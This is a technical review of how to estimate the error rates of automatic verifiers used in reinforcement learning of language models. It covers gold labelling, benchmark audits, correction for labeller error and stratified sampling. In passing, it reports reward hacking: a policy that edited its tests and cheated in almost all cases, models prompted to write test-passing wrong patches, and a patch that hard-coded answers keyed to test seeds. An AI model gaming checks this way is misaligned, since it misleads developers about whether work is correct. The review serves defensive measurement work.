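# Estimating verifier precision and recall before and during reinforcement learning

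## What it means for a verifier to be wrong, and why the rate is hard to know

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model using an automatic check, rather than a person, to determine which outputs earn a reward. Developers use it after a model's initial training on text, mainly to improve mathematics, programming and step-by-step reasoning. The check is usually called the verifier, and the model being trained is called the policy.

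In each training step, the policy writes several answers, called rollouts, to a prompt such as a competition problem. The verifier accepts (reward 1) or rejects (reward 0) each rollout. The algorithm, usually Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then makes the rollouts that scored above the average for their prompt more likely and the rest less likely. After some hundreds of steps, the policy produces more of whatever the verifier accepts. The algorithm has no other information about correctness, so when the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the update strengthens the behaviour behind it just as it would for a right one.

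Verifiers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies that measure these errors, analyse their effect on training or try to repair them. It is the best single overview of the subject, but its evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

### Kinds of verifier and sources of error

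Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers by what they compare an output with. An answer checker compares the final answer with a reference answer. According to *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), the checker extracts part of the output, normalises it (for example, by stripping spaces or converting a fraction), and tests whether the result is equivalent to the reference. The choices made at each step strongly affect which answers the checker accepts. Xin rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning and had four checkers compare each rewrite with the original. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two settings of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs.

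The second kind of verifier runs the output to check that a program passes a set of unit tests or that a proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof. Tests cover only some of the inputs a program might meet, so their typical mistake is to accept an incorrect program. According to Gupta and Joshi, measured pass rates on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, fell by as much as 28.9% when researchers increased the number of tests 80-fold.

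The third kind of verifier is a judging model, a language model that reads an output and accepts or rejects it. Judging models are the obvious choice in medicine, law or open-ended writing, where no program can check the output, but they tend to accept too much. Gupta and Joshi report one judge that wrongly accepted 33.6% and wrongly rejected 16.2% on a set of mathematics problems where a rule-based checker wrongly accepted nothing and wrongly rejected 10.4%. Some judges will approve a response that consists of a single colon. But the kind of verifier does not determine which error it makes more often. One model that the survey covers accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

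A wrong verdict can come from the reference answer, the extraction of the model's answer, the extraction settings, or the check itself. The reference answer may be wrong or incomplete; Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions have errors. Under the default settings of one library in Xin's audit, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, and a full stop after a correct expression could get it rejected. One of Xin's checkers tolerates a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it rejects every off-by-one answer when the reference is below 10,000 and accepts every one when the reference is 10,000 or more.

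The fourth source of error is the policy's access to the checker. If the policy can edit the tests or the program that runs them, it can change what they check. Gupta and Joshi list a training run of this type in which the policy ended up cheating in 99.9% of cases and solving 1.2% of the problems. An audit of the original checker might have found nothing wrong with it.

### Verdict against truth

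Counting a verifier's errors requires a more reliable judgment to compare its verdicts against. A gold label is the best available judgment of whether an output is correct, made independently of the verifier. An audit set is a collection of outputs that have both a verdict and a gold label. Each output in the set falls into one of four cells, depending on its verdict and its gold label.

| | Output is correct | Output is incorrect |
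|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Verifier rejects | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The rates in this field are all ratios of these four counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of accepted outputs that are correct.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts. Other names for it are sensitivity and true-positive rate.
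- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts.
- False-negative rate = FN / (TP + FN), the share of correct outputs that the verifier rejects. It equals one minus recall.
- Acceptance rate = (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts.
- Youden's J = recall − false-positive rate.

With rewards of 0 and 1, J is the average reward of a correct output minus the average reward of an incorrect one. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. When J is 0, the reward carries no information about correctness, and when J is negative, incorrect outputs earn more reward on average than correct ones. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use the sign of J as the basis for a theory of training.

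"Correct" in the table means correct as the designer intended, and that intention is sometimes unclear. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a right answer reached by faulty reasoning, which is a true positive if the designer cares about the answer and a false positive if the designer cares about the reasoning.

Some verifiers don't fit the table directly. A checker may crash or run out of time, leaving some outputs without a verdict. One of Xin's four checkers returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewritten answers, but all of those verdicts were right, so its whole shortfall came from crashes. Xin therefore reports coverage (the share of inputs that get a verdict) separately; otherwise a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have a false-positive rate of zero. Other verifiers give partial rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good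 Enough*, reward a program by the share of its unit tests that it passes, and judging models often check an output against a list of criteria and the results are added up. The four cells can then count individual tests or criteria instead of whole outputs, and readers need to know which.

### Why precision moves when the verifier does not

The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with one minus precision. Both concern wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, but the first divides them by all the incorrect outputs and the second by all the accepted ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call the second quantity the "hacked share". How far apart the two lie depends on how often the policy is right. If π is the share of outputs that are correct, then

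precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

Suppose a verifier with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate checks 10,000 outputs from a weak, a middling and a strong policy.

| Share of outputs correct | Correct and accepted | Incorrect and accepted | Precision | Share of rejected outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 190 | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 97.9% | 4.9% |
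| 90% | 8,550 | 20 | 99.8% | 31.5% |

All three rows use the same verifier. On the weak policy's outputs, more than a quarter of the rewards go to wrong answers, compared with about one in 430 on the strong policy's. So if the verifier's two error rates stayed fixed, precision would rise as a policy improved during training and fall again after a switch to harder prompts.

This makes precision a poor basis for comparing verifiers that graded different policies. Plesner and colleagues trained one policy with a small judging model and another with a larger one. Both judges had recall above 90%, and the small judge had lower precision. But each judge graded the outputs of the policy it was training, and the small judge's policy was worse, which by itself lowers precision. Plesner and colleagues point out that both judges would have to grade the same responses to separate the quality of the judge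 from the quality of the policy.

The last column of the table can mislead in a similar way. With the strong policy, nearly a third of the rejected outputs are correct, although the verifier rejects only 5% of correct outputs. Papers are not always careful about this distinction. The abstract of *TinyV*, a paper on wrong rejections in mathematics, gives its figure of "over 38%" as a share of model-generated responses, while Gupta and Joshi give the paper's result as 38.5% of *rejected* responses. A false-negative rate would instead be a share of correct responses. An error figure is close to useless without its denominator, so it is worth checking that both studies state theirs before comparing them.

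### Natural and worst-case rates

Even with the denominator fixed, a verifier's false-positive rate depends on which incorrect outputs it grades. The natural rate is the error rate on outputs that a policy produces without being told to fool the verifier. The worst-case rate is the error rate on outputs found by searching for the verifier's mistakes.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, provides figures of both types for software tests. The worst-case test used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. A language model was given the bug report, the tests and the first lines of the true fix, and had to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Rajan counted a success only if the patch also behaved differently from the true fix when run. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks,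 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8% over three runs. The tests were the same for both models, so a worst-case rate depends on the attacker as well as the verifier, and it is a lower bound on what a better attacker could find.

To study ordinary behaviour, Rajan examined 873 patches from the training data of an open coding agent. All of them had passed their tests, and none was identical to the reference fix. A model-based review judged 6.9% of them to be wrong. The ratio between this figure and the 57.8% means little, because the first is a share of accepted patches, the second is a share of tasks, and they come from different sets of tasks. Still, a determined attacker could get a wrong patch past the tests on most tasks, while few of the accepted patches from ordinary work were judged wrong.

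A "natural" wrong patch can still exploit the tests, though. One of them recognised the random seeds the tests used and returned answers from a prepared table. A policy in reinforcement learning sits somewhere between the two cases, because nobody tells it to fool the verifier but it earns a reward whenever it does.

### Why the rates are hard to learn

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers use a cheap verifier because an accurate one is too expensive or does not exist. For the same reason, it is hard to measure how often the cheap verifier is wrong. Experimenters often avoid this problem by studying tasks where they already have a reliable way to check answers. Plesner and colleagues, for instance, used a judging model in place of unit tests they already had, so they could compute the model's precision and recall on every training batch.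 They note that for tasks without such tests, measuring precision and recall would require costly human labelling at each evaluation.

Training logs cannot replace gold labels. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a case where everything the verifier accepts is correct with one where some of it is wrong. The verifier is the same in both, so it gives the same rewards, the policy receives the same updates, and the logs have the same distribution. However long the run, no monitor can distinguish the two cases without some information about correctness from outside those logs.

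False positives can also be so rare that a sample misses them. In the last row of the table above, the verifier wrongly accepts 20 of 10,000 outputs. A random audit of 500 outputs would contain one of these errors on average, and about 37% of the time it would contain none. Egashira and colleagues found that training can collapse even when the initial false-positive rate is very low.

As the policy changes during training, the verifier's two error rates may drift if its errors depend on some feature of the output, such as a keyword or a format, because the policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature. If errors are random, both rates stay constant whatever the policy writes. Almost all the error rates in Gupta and Joshi's survey were measured on a fixed set of outputs.

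They propose a reporting protocol partly in response to this. Researchers would name the verifier, its version and its extraction settings, and report the false-positive and false-negative rates (or J with an interval) on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. For judging models, the protocol adds adversarial probes and the rate of invalid responses. It also includes a trusted measure of correctness alongside the training reward, so that readers can see whether the two diverge.

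### Four ways to measure, three disagreements

Researchers have taken four approaches to the problem, and nothing prevents a project from combining them.

- Label a random sample: gold labels on outputs drawn by chance give an estimate with a known margin of error, and where people are too expensive a stronger model can supply the labels, as the "golden verifier" does in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026).
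- Compare verifiers with one another: the pattern of agreement among several verifiers contains information about the error rates of each and needs few gold labels or none, provided the verifiers do not all make the same mistakes.
- Attack the verifier: since training may find errors that a random sample misses, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends looking for them beforehand by fuzzing, which means bombarding the verifier with generated inputs.
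- Keep relabelling: because the outputs change, gold labels have to come from the current policy throughout training, an approach that fits the audits of accepted responses that Moya and colleagues build into the training itself.

Three disputes underlie the choice among these. The first is whether to use labels to measure wrong acceptances or wrong rejections; Gupta and Joshi list the conflicting advice to favour precision or to maximise J among the field's open disagreements. The second is whether error rates change during training. Egashira and colleagues saw them change in controlled experiments, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found no growth in false positives over 400 training steps with an ordinary set of programming tests. The third is whether a measurement made before training predicts what will happen during it. Zhang's advance audit predicted which tasks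 would reward wrong programs, but in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues, the initial error rates were not enough to distinguish a run that would only slow down from one that would collapse.

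## First view, measure by labelling a sample: where trustworthy labels come from

Proponents of the first approach want developers to test a verifier before training anything on its rewards, much as the makers of a new blood test try it on patients whose condition doctors have already established by a better method. Developers draw outputs at random, obtain a gold label for each, count the verifier's disagreements with those labels, and compute precision and recall with a margin of error. The calculation is easy, and nearly all the difficulty lies in finding a way to label outputs that is more reliable than the verifier.

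Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) did a small audit of this kind in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find counterexamples to false theorems, using short programs written by a language model to check them. The programs take shortcuts that are incomplete in theory, so judging their source code was slow and largely subjective. The researchers judged the programs' decisions instead, because the reward depends on them. One researcher with graduate training in the relevant mathematics checked 177 counterexamples that models had produced on held-out problems, and confirmed 99 of the programs' 101 acceptances and 74 of their 76 rejections. The paper reports a false-accept rate of 2.0%, which is one minus precision, not the false-positive rate.

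That number is usable, and getting it took only one person's time. But it depends on that one reader's judgement, and if they had mistakenly passed two bad counterexamples, the true error would be twice the reported one.

### People working to written rules

Expert judgment is the most general source of gold labels, since an expert can find both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. The labels are more trustworthy if the experts follow written rules, so that they all apply the same criteria, and if they don't know the verifier's verdict, which might bias them towards agreeing with it.

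*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) shows the work that trustworthy labels require. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of 731 programming tasks from real repositories, and automated audits had flagged suspected problems in 200 of them. Twenty-three engineers judged every suspected problem by the criterion that the task description must state any behaviour of the reference solution that a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution implements it. They recorded whether each suspicion held fully, partly or not at all, and cited the file and line. When someone repaired a description, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a program from the new text alone. The repair went into the release only if that program passed the hidden tests. The engineers spent 404 hours, or about two for each flagged task.

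The labelling rules can matter as much as the reviewers. As Zhang refined a written specification of what counts as wrong code, the share of programs confirmed to be wrong in one pool of outputs fell from 68.8% to 47.6%.

Experts also disagree with established facts, and METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how often. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and did not tell the maintainers who had written what. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, partly because they judge style and project standards as well as correctness, and so can reject a patch that fixes the bug. METR also told them that the patches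 had passed an automated grader, so the review was not blind to the verdict.

People who label patches by reading the code can also miss faults that show only when the program runs. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers have determined whether a patch is correct. It describes one study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Five developers assessed each patch, and all five agreed on 118 of them. The researchers then generated tests, which exposed faults in several patches that earlier labellers had passed.

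### More tests, and a reference solution to run alongside

For programs, getting labels from a much larger test suite takes less effort. PatchDiff, another study in the review by Wu and colleagues, ran every test written by the projects' developers on 877 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, and 68 failed. Because a program must still pass all the original tests, adding tests can only turn acceptances into rejections, so it can reveal a verifier's false positives but not its false negatives.

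The added tests may be wrong too. SWE-ABS, a strengthened version of the same benchmark, reports that an inspection of its new tests found that those for 53 of 500 tasks required some incidental behaviour of the reference patch, so a valid alternative would have failed.

PatchDiff also ran each patch and the reference solution on the same generated inputs and looked for differences in behaviour. This flagged 260 of the 877 patches, including 215 that the larger suite had missed. A flagged patch may still be correct, because the task may not specify the behaviour or the reference may do something the task doesn't require. The researchers examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain.

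Finding no difference doesn't show that a program is correct, because an untested input might still reveal one. Running a program beside a reference is best at exposing false positives. If a rejected program matches the reference on thousands of inputs, the rejection may be a false negative, but a person still has to decide. The method is also good for checking old labels. In a set of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct, generated tests found 16 discrepancies, of which ten were labelling mistakes and six were false alarms.

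### Answers that are equivalent by construction

Xin's audit of September 2026 needs no adjudication because it tests checkers on rewritten reference answers. If a rewrite cannot change an answer's meaning, the result is correct by construction, so a checker that rejects it has provably returned a false negative. If a rewrite does change the meaning, for example by adding one to a number, a checker that accepts the result has provably returned a false positive. Because no one had to label the answers by hand, the audit could be very large. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic and the rest from mathematics datasets, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers.

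Each checker ran in a separate process with a limit of five seconds per answer, and Xin scored it only on the kinds of rewrite it was meant to handle. For example, a checker that was not meant to extract an answer from a box was not penalised for failing to do so.

| Checker | Rewrites scored | Accepted | No verdict | Accepted, without synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 28,570 | 95.2% | 0% | 87.8% |
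| Three-step cascade (text, number, algebra) | 31,266 | 87.3% | 12.7% | 88.3% |
| math-verify, LaTeX setting | 31,266 | 79.9% | 0% | 84.1% |
| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 22,953 | 53.8% | 0% | 57.5% |

Given the wide spread, an earlier published finding that an evaluation harness accepts about 94% of its own reference answers seems specific to that harness. The exact ranking is less certain. Xin writes that it holds without the synthetic answers, but the top two checkers swap places and the spread narrows from about 41 points to 31. The four checkers were also tested on somewhat different sets of rewrites, as the second column shows.

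Developers can see what to fix by breaking the failures down by type. The plain-expression setting rejected 50.0% of 15,704 rewrites that changed only spaces or punctuation, while the string normaliser rejected 4.4%. On square roots, the string normaliser rejected 35.1% and the LaTeX setting rejected 0.2%.

The off-by-one test shows that an overall rate can mislead. The cascade's numerical step tolerates a relative error of one part in ten thousand. Of the 1,287 off-by-one answers it returned verdicts on, it rejected all 1,081 with a reference below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a reference of 10,000 or more. The overall false-positive rate of 16.0% is therefore just the share of large numbers in Xin's collection. An audit on school problems with small answers would find a rate of zero and miss the fault. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

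This method finds only the errors that somebody thought to construct, and it treats the reference answer as correct, so it can't detect a wrong one. It also doesn't measure the verifier's recall on a policy's outputs during training because, as Xin acknowledges, models don't produce the 43 kinds of rewrite in equal numbers. Xin still calls these rejection rates a lower bound on the rate for real model outputs, but the real rate could be lower, because a policy may never produce some of the rewrites that the verifier rejects, such as an answer ending with a full stop.

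### Errors in the references themselves

Many verifiers use a dataset's definition of correctness, and audits of the SWE-bench family show that this definition can be badly wrong. The tests come from the project developers' original fix and can require details that only those developers knew. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes tests that were too specific or even unrelated to the issue. The company had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks to produce a cleaner set of 500.

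The cleaning was incomplete. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name crashes the test. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description didn't specify. One such task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

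The 59.4% applies to tasks chosen because models kept failing them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the rest. METR got a far lower figure from the same benchmark. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for one issue. That figure is probably too low, because these maintainers also rejected a third of the patches that their own projects had merged.

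OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed those tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken, while a separate review by engineers found 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports one person's audit of the whole set, which put the unsolvable share at 15 to 24%.

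Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed 480 tasks (66%). This share is not an error rate, because in 223 cases they changed only grading files, for instance to stop a script from running the whole repository's tests. The most common fault in the tasks themselves was a test that required something the description did not state, which affected 141 tasks. Weak tests, which let wrong programs through, affected 34.

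All these figures are counts of tasks, but a false-negative rate is measured over outputs, and a faulty test may reject only some of the correct solutions to its task. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the data company Datacurve tried to measure error rates over outputs. It drew 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each and had a language model judge the patches. The tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, according to the judge's labels. These figures need independent confirmation because Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark and used a model as the only labeller.

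Reference labels for other kinds of task have similar problems. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It inspects files, databases and screenshots to check whether the agent did what the user asked. They ran it on 814 recorded attempts from three benchmarks, and its verdict contradicted the benchmark's label on 81. A model from a different family then judged those 81 without seeing the label or the verdict. It agreed with VeriCUA on 51 and with the benchmark on 20, and left 10 undecided. A second model reached a decision on 51 of the 81 and agreed with VeriCUA on 34 of those.

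If the first model was right about its 51, at least 6% of the benchmark labels were wrong. More could be wrong, because nobody reread the 733 attempts without a flag, where VeriCUA and the label may both be wrong. Label errors can greatly change a measured error rate. On the OSWorld benchmark, Sun and colleagues count 28 false positives in live runs (a rate of 13.9%), but they believe about 18 of these were successes that the official check had marked as failures. Without those 18, the rate would be roughly 5.5%.

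### What a few wrong labels do to a small error rate

Let e be the true share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Let a be the chance that the labeller marks a wrong output as wrong, and b the chance that the labeller marks a correct output as wrong. Then

apparent error = e × a + (1 − e) × b.

If a verifier has a true precision of 99% and a labeller is right 97% of the time on both correct and incorrect outputs, then e = 0.01, a = 0.97 and b = 0.03. Of 1,000 accepted outputs, 10 are wrong, and the labeller catches 9.7 of them on average. The labeller also marks an average of 29.7 of the 990 correct outputs as wrong. The apparent error is therefore 3.9% instead of 1%, and about three-quarters of the apparent errors are correct outputs that were mislabelled. Even a verifier that never accepted a wrong output would have an apparent error of 3%. Labelling more outputs reduces the sampling error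 but does not remove this bias.

The damage is worst where verifiers are good. With a true error of 20%, the same labeller would report 21.8%, which hardly matters.

Someone who knows a and b can turn the formula round:

e = (apparent error − b) / (a − b).

The denominator is the labeller's own Youden's J. Sherwin (2022), *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the full version for medical tests, which corrects both error rates at once. In Sherwin's example, a test has an apparent sensitivity of 76% (the share of patients with the disease it detects) and an apparent specificity of 80% (the share of patients without the disease it clears). If the reference method has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the test's corrected figures are 91% and 86%. If the reference method has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%, they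 are 85% and 100%.

As those two answers show, the correction is only as good as the auditor's knowledge of the reference labeller. In the example of the 99% verifier, suppose the auditor knows only that the labeller's error rate b is between 2% and 4%. The corrected verifier error is 2.0% if b is 2%, but negative if b is 4%. The results vary this much because b is uncertain by one percentage point either way, which is as large as the verifier's actual error rate.

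Sherwin also assumes that the test and the reference make their mistakes independently, which is reasonable when they work by different mechanisms. The review *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that the bias can go the other way if they tend to fail on the same cases. A wrong proof that persuades a judging model may well persuade a tired reviewer. If the labeller misses half of the wrong outputs that got past the verifier and never marks a correct one wrong, a true error rate of 1% will look like 0.5%.

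### Repairing the estimate

The remedy that takes the least work is to read every apparent error a second time. The example has about 39 among 1,000 accepted outputs. A second reader of the same quality, judging independently, will on average confirm 9.4 of the genuine errors and 0.9 of the false alarms. The estimated error rate drops from 3.9% to 1.03%, with 4% more work.

Medical statisticians have long objected to retesting only the cases where a test and its reference disagree, which they call discrepant resolution. An appendix to the US drug and device regulator's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (FDA, 2007) covers its problems, and the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says that researchers typically advise against it because it biases the estimates. Rereading apparent errors can only remove errors from the count, and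 a wrong output that the first reader passed is never reread. In the example, this misses 0.3 of the 10 errors, which is harmless, but it would miss five if the labeller missed half of what the verifier misses. The solution is to reread a random sample of the agreements as well and scale up the errors found there. Sun and colleagues reread only disagreements in their audit, so the rereading is good evidence that some labels are wrong but poor evidence of how many.

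Mixing outputs of known status in with the rest gives a direct estimate of the labeller's errors. METR used 47 merged patches this way. If all 47 were correct, the maintainers' b, the share of correct patches they rejected, was 32%. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which raised a rate of 34% to 50%. This correction assumes that the labeller never approves a wrong patch, a generous assumption that METR does not state.

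Labellers also need an "unclear" option. If they are forced to choose when they can't tell, some of their guesses will be wrong, in either direction, and readers of the results can't detect those errors. With an "unclear" class, the auditor can compute the rate twice, counting the unclear outputs first as correct and then as wrong. For the 77 PatchDiff patches, this puts the share of wrong ones between 29% and 95%. The range is wide, but it fairly reflects what the reading established. When the labeller's own error rates, a and b, are uncertain, the auditor can likewise compute results for a range of assumed values. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* (2026) recomputed the software's accuracy for a grid of assumed reference errors and reported the resulting range.

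Agreement between reviewers belongs in the report too, but the plain percentage is nearly useless when errors are rare. Two reviewers who each condemn 2% of outputs at random will agree 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 0 for these two reviewers and 1 for a pair who always agree. The medical paper *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* (2012) recommends including several expert readings in the study so that researchers can measure kappa directly and correct for it. Labels with a high kappa can still be wrong, because two reviewers can share a misconception.

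### Whether models may serve as labellers

At two hours per task, few projects can collect human labels for more than a few hundred outputs. Models are the obvious substitute, and the case for using them has become much stronger. Dan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. A model that capable is not clearly worse at judging a patch than a contractor with a few hours, and human reviewers have a mixed record.

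Direct comparisons with engineers suggest that agents both miss real faults and report false ones. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. They differed most on tests that check too little, which engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent review in 4.1%. Such tests produce false positives, so if the engineers were right, the agents missed more than half of the faults that matter most for precision. In the work of Dan and colleagues, engineers left 45 tasks unchanged because the agents' complaints did not hold up.

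A model makes a good labeller when it has evidence that the verifier lacked and makes different mistakes, which probably matters more than its general ability. A model that can run code and read the whole repository meets these conditions when the verifier is a string comparison or a thin test suite. It meets them much less well when the verifier is another language model, particularly one from the same family, because an output that fools one may fool both. The "golden verifier" of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* needs the same scrutiny.

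A sensible compromise is to have a model label every output and people label a random sample of the same outputs without seeing the model's labels. Comparing the two sets of labels on that sample gives a and b for the model, which the correction formula uses to adjust the model's results. Datacurve's figures lack this step, which is the main reason to treat them as tentative.

### Keeping an audit set usable

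An audit set remains useful after the audit only if it is well documented. Each entry needs the prompt, the full output, the policy checkpoint that generated it, the verifier's version and settings, the verdict, and every label with the reasons for it. It also needs the probability with which the auditor selected that output, so that others can reweight the results if the sample's mix of acceptances and rejections differs from the mix in use. For example, Zouak and colleagues drew 101 acceptances and 76 rejections, so their overall accuracy of 97.7% describes the verifier in use only if it accepts about 57% of the outputs it checks.

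For programs, Wu and colleagues add the versions of all dependencies, the tests that ran, and any that were skipped or timed out. These details matter because, in one study they review, correcting the program that reads the test logs changed the outcome for 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified, even though the patches and tests stayed the same.

An audit set needs updating when either the verifier or the policy changes. A new verifier requires much less work, because its developers can run it on the stored outputs and keep the gold labels. When the policy changes, the stored outputs no longer represent the verifier's inputs, so developers need to collect and label new ones. Wu and colleagues describe a test of nine methods for detecting bad patches, using 1,988 patches from a different repair tool. Methods that relied on similarity or learned patterns did worse on these patches than on those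 used in their original evaluations.

The set must also stay out of training. If the policy trains on the audited prompts, its outputs on them will no longer be typical of its outputs on other prompts. If a judging model trains on the gold labels, its measured error on those outputs will be lower than its true error. Keeping the set out of training is hard when the data is public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce reference fixes or task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified, in some cases word for word. It also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. OpenAI advises publishers of such sets to password-protect them, and developers to filter their training data for canary strings, which are unique markers that identify a file as test material.

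## Choosing which accepted and rejected outputs to label

Even perfect gold labels give a wrong error rate if the auditor labels the wrong outputs. The usual mistake is to label only accepted outputs because those received a reward. Suppose an auditor labels 300 accepted outputs and finds 294 correct. That is a sound estimate of precision (98%), but it contains no information about recall. Recall computed from this sample is 100%, however many correct outputs the verifier rejects elsewhere, because the sample contains no rejected outputs. The false-positive rate is also 100%, because every incorrect output in the sample was accepted.

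### Verification bias

Medical researchers call a milder form of this mistake verification bias. The most reliable test for a disease is often a biopsy or an operation, so doctors order it for most patients with a positive screening result and for few with a negative one. A study that counts only patients who had the reliable test leaves out most of those whose disease the screening test missed, which makes the screening test's sensitivity look too high. It also leaves out most of the healthy patients whom the screening test correctly cleared, which makes the test's specificity look too low.

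A verifier audit has the same error if the auditor labels a larger share of accepted outputs than of rejected ones and then adds up the labels without weighting them. In the example below, the verifier accepted 400 of 1,000 outputs. The auditor labels all 400, but only a random 60 of the 600 rejected.

| | Labelled | Correct among labelled | Incorrect among labelled | Correct, scaled up | Incorrect, scaled up |
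|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (400) | 400 | 392 | 8 | 392 | 8 |
| Rejected (600) | 60 | 3 | 57 | 30 | 570 |

The labelled counts alone give a recall of 392/395 = 99.2% and a false-positive rate of 8/65 = 12.3%. The scaled-up counts give 392/422 = 92.9% and 8/578 = 1.4%. The raw figures therefore greatly understate how often the verifier rejects correct outputs and overstate its false-positive rate about ninefold.

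Begg and Greenes published this scaling-up correction in 1983. For each screening result, they take the share of definitively tested patients who had the disease, apply it to everyone with that result, and then compute sensitivity and specificity. This works if the decision to order the definitive test depended only on the screening result and other recorded facts, which the correction can also take into account.

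Labelling only suspicious outputs biases the recall estimate. Suppose a verifier accepts 392 correct outputs and rejects 600 outputs, 30 of which are correct, so its true recall is 392/422 = 92.9%. Of the rejected outputs, 60 look right at a glance, and 20 of those are correct. An auditor who labels only those 60 and treats the 20 as the total gets a recall of 392/412 = 95.1%. An auditor who assumes that a third of all 600 are correct, as in the labelled 60, gets 392/592 = 66.2%. Auditors can avoid both biases by recording which outputs looked suspicious, labelling a random sample of the rest too, and scaling up each group separately.

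### The two-stratum estimator

The simplest sound design is to draw one random sample from the accepted outputs and another from the rejected ones. Survey statisticians call groups sampled separately like this strata. Let a be the acceptance rate, which the training logs give exactly. Let P be the precision and m the share of rejected outputs that are correct. Every output then falls into one of four cells, with these shares of the total:

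- accepted and correct: aP
- accepted and incorrect: a(1 − P)
- rejected and correct: (1 − a)m
- rejected and incorrect: (1 − a)(1 − m)

The two rates follow from these shares:

recall = aP / (aP + (1 − a)m)

false-positive rate = a(1 − P) / (a(1 − P) + (1 − a)(1 − m)).

Suppose a verifier accepts 40,000 of 100,000 rollouts. An auditor labels 300 accepted outputs and finds 6 wrong, so the estimated precision, P, is 98%. The auditor also labels 300 rejected outputs and finds 15 correct, so the estimated share of rejected outputs that are correct, m, is 5%. At these rates, the accepted outputs include 39,200 correct and 800 incorrect, and the rejected outputs include 3,000 correct and 57,000 incorrect. Estimated recall is then 39,200/42,200 = 92.9%, and the estimated false-positive rate is 800/57,800 = 1.4%. Without labels on rejected outputs, m could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so recall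 could be anywhere from 39.5% to 100%.

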